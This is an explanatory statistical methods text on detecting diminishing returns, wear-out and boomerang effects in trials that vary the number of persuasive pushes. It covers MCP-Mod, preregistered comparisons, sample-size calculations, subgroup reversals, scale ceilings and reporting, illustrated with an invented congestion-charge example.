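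Drug researchers often use a method called MCP-Mod, in which they specify several possible dose-response curves before a trial. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) describes its two stages. Researchers first test whether the response changes with the dose in a way that resembles any of these curves, while limiting the overall chance of a false finding. If it does, they estimate the response, often by averaging over the curves.

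For each curve, the researchers calculate the weights that would best detect its shape, as *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (2013) describes. If the groups are the same size, each weight is proportional to the expected effect at that dose minus the average effect across the doses. The invented effects of 0, 5, 9, 5 and −7 average 2.4, so the weights are −2.4, 2.6, 6.6, 2.6 and −9.4. The test multiplies each group's average by its weight and adds the results.

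A significant total doesn't prove that the effect peaks. If every dose above zero had the same effect of 5 points, the total would be 5 × (2.6 + 6.6 + 2.6 − 9.4), or 12. In a large trial, this could be significant even though the effect never fell, because the first stage tests only against a completely flat response. The tester has to check for a decline separately.

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) advises using MCP-Mod with great care, or not at all, when treatments differ in drug and timing as well as dose. A persuasion trial would face the same difficulty if it mixed repeated and new arguments, or varied the interval between pushes.

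### Comparing doses chosen in advance

The simplest approach is to compare the averages of particular dose groups. The tester chooses the comparisons and registers them publicly before collecting data. For the congestion charge, comparing 10 pushes with 6 would test for wear-out, and comparing 14 with 0 would test for a boomerang. Random assignment makes these comparisons valid whatever the shape of the curve.

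Choosing the best dose after seeing the results would exaggerate any fall in persuasion at higher doses. Suppose four doses have exactly the same effect, and each group has 200 people with a residual standard deviation of 15. The highest of the four group averages will, on average, be about 1.1 points above the true value by chance, so comparing it with a higher dose makes wear-out look more likely than it is.

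The tester may still choose the wrong comparison. If the effect peaks at 3 pushes, then falls and levels out by 6, comparing 6 with 10 will miss the decline. Registering several comparisons helps, but the tester then needs a stricter standard for each one. With three comparisons, a simple rule is to require *p* < 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

If the tester expects the effect to level off and then collapse only at the top dose, they can pool the lower doses. *Trend tests for the evaluation of exposure-response relationships in epidemiological exposure studies* notes that no trend test is the most powerful for every dose-response shape, and that pooling the lower doses works best when only the highest differs in effect. Comparing the top dose with the average of three equally effective lower doses takes a third fewer people per group than comparing it with just one of them. But if the lower doses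 differ in effect, pooling them may hide the peak.

If the effect has a single peak, direct comparisons can at best show that the peak lies between the doses on either side of the most effective one tested. The tester can narrow that range by running a second trial with more doses inside it.

| Method | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes at both ends | The chosen curve has the right shape | Finds false peaks when the effect only levels off |
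| Two lines | Average slopes describe the low and high doses well enough | Few doses, or a fall followed by a recovery |
| Flexible curve | The chosen smoothness is suitable | Few doses, or results that depend on the smoothing |
| Chosen doses | The tester picked useful comparisons | Misses changes between or beyond those doses |

In most trials of repeated pressure, testers should use preregistered comparisons to decide whether the effect falls. They can then fit a curve to estimate where it falls, as long as they report results for more than one plausible curve shape.

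### How many people a test needs

To compare two dose groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *D*²

Here *s* is the residual standard deviation and *D* is the difference the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *s* = 15, the comparisons on the invented curve need these numbers:

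| Comparison | Difference (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 14 pushes with none | 7 | 73 |
| 10 pushes with 6 | 4 | 221 |
| 8 pushes with 6 | 1 | About 3,530 |
| 7 pushes with 6 | 0.25 | About 56,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Effects near a peak are nearly equal, so comparing neighbouring doses there would take too many people to be practical. Kostyshak makes the same point about dividing data into narrow groups and testing each against the next. Testers should therefore space the doses widely and accept an approximate turning point.

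Detecting diminishing returns can take more people than detecting wear-out. On the invented curve, the first two pushes add 2.5 points each and the next four add 1 point each, a difference of 1.5 points per push. Detecting that difference takes about 687 people in each of the three groups (0, 2 and 6 pushes), because the estimate combines the errors of three averages and gives the middle one extra weight.

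Adjusting for starting attitudes reduces the number of people a test needs. If final answers have a standard deviation of 27 points and a correlation of 0.83 with starting answers, adjustment lowers the residual standard deviation to 27 × √(1 − 0.83²), or about 15. Without adjustment, detecting a fall of 4 points would take about 716 people per group instead of 221. These figures count only people who answer the final question, so the tester has to recruit extra to cover those who quit.

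### When the average hides a reversal

Suppose the effect after 6 pushes is 9 points for everyone. Four more pushes raise it to 13 for half the listeners and lower it to 5 for the other half. The average is still 9 points, so comparing 6 pushes with 10 shows no change even though half the listeners have reached wear-out. A larger sample would only make the tester more confident that the average hadn't changed.

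Guess and Coppock checked the spread of opinions for signs of hidden reversals, but here such reversals would hardly change the spread. If the residual standard deviation was 15 after 6 pushes, moving half the people up by 4 points and half down by 4 would raise it to √(225 + 16), or about 15.5. Detecting an increase that small would take roughly 6,650 people per group, even if the answers followed a bell curve.

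The reversal is much easier to find if the tester knows who is likely to turn. If the two halves were supporters and opponents of the charge, extra pushes would change the effect by +4 points in one group and −4 in the other. Detecting this 8-point difference would require only about 221 people at each dose, split equally between the groups, compared with about 883 for a 4-point difference.

The tester should name such subgroups before the trial and define them by something measured beforehand. Starting attitude is a good choice, as So and Song's results suggest, and so is a questionnaire score for how prone people are to reactance. Dividing people by how angry they were afterwards would be a mistake, because the pushes may have caused the anger, and the people angry after 10 pushes would then differ from those angry after 6.

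The important test compares the effect of extra pushes between subgroups. A significant fall among opponents and a non-significant one among supporters don't show that the groups differ, because the two falls may be almost the same size. With several subgroups, the tester also has to limit the overall chance of a false finding. *A multiple comparison procedure for dose-finding trials with subpopulations* (2018) extends MCP-Mod's candidate curves to this situation.

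A tester who wants to use one limit for everyone has to show that the subgroups respond similarly, and failing to find a difference is not enough. *Assessing the similarity of dose response and target doses* (2016) gives a method for two separate subgroups. The tester fits a curve to each, calculates a confidence interval for the largest gap between the curves at any dose, and concludes that the curves are similar only if the whole interval lies within a margin set in advance. For the congestion charge, that margin might be 3 points.

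### Ceilings and floors

The agreement scale stops at 100, which can distort the dose curve. Suppose half the listeners start at 60 and half at 95, and every push would move each of them 2 points if the scale had no upper limit. The recorded effects would be:

| Pushes | Those starting at 60 | Those starting at 95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| 6 | +12 | +5 | +8.5 |
| 10 | +20 | +5 | +12.5 |

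The average gain per push falls from 2 points over the first two pushes to about 1.1 over the next four. The scale's ceiling accounts for the entire drop, so the drop is not evidence of diminishing returns. The ceiling also makes supporters seem less responsive than other listeners.

A ceiling can also hide wear-out. If someone's support is stronger than the scale can record, it may fall quite far before they answer below 100. A floor can hide most of a boomerang effect among the people most likely to show one, because an opponent who starts at 3 can drop only 3 points.

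The tester can avoid much of this by using issues with moderate support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The tester can also repeat the analysis without people who started above 90 or below 10. Excluding people based on their final answers would be wrong, because the pushes affected those answers. If scores drop among people who started near the top, the tester needs to compare them with similar people in the control group, because regression to the mean alone would lower their scores.

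### What to report

A reader needs the following information to judge a claim about a peak or reversal:

- What counted as one unit of dose, and how many units the persuader delivered in each group.
- How many people the tester assigned to each dose and how many gave a final answer.
- What the control group did, which outcome the tester measured, and when.
- The average effect at every tested dose, with its interval, beside any fitted curve.
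- Which comparisons, curves and subgroups the tester chose before seeing the data.
- The turning point and break-even dose with intervals, and whether they lie inside the tested range.
- How far these estimates move when the tester fits another plausible curve.
- The smallest difference the trial had an 80% chance of detecting.
- The share of answers at the top and bottom of the scale, by dose.
- Separate verdicts on diminishing returns, wear-out and boomerang.

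The verdicts should be separate because they come from different comparisons and can differ in certainty. Suppose the congestion charge trial has 221 people per group and produces exactly the invented averages:

| Question | Comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Gain per push from 2 to 6, minus gain per push from 0 to 2 | −1.5 (−3.3 to +0.3) | Uncertain |
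| Wear-out | 10 pushes minus 6 | −4 (−6.8 to −1.2) | Found |
| Boomerang at 10 pushes | 10 pushes minus none | +5 (+2.2 to +7.8) | Ruled out on average |
| Boomerang at 14 pushes | 14 pushes minus none | −7 (−9.8 to −4.2) | Found |

Reporting only that "persuasion backfired" would omit the difference between 10 and 14 pushes. Reporting that the early pushes had no diminishing returns would also be wrong, because the interval includes a drop of more than 3 points per push.

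When a trial finds no wear-out, researchers should report how large a fall the data can rule out. If the estimated difference between 10 and 6 pushes were 0 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +2.8, the trial would rule out an average fall of 4 points but not one of 2.
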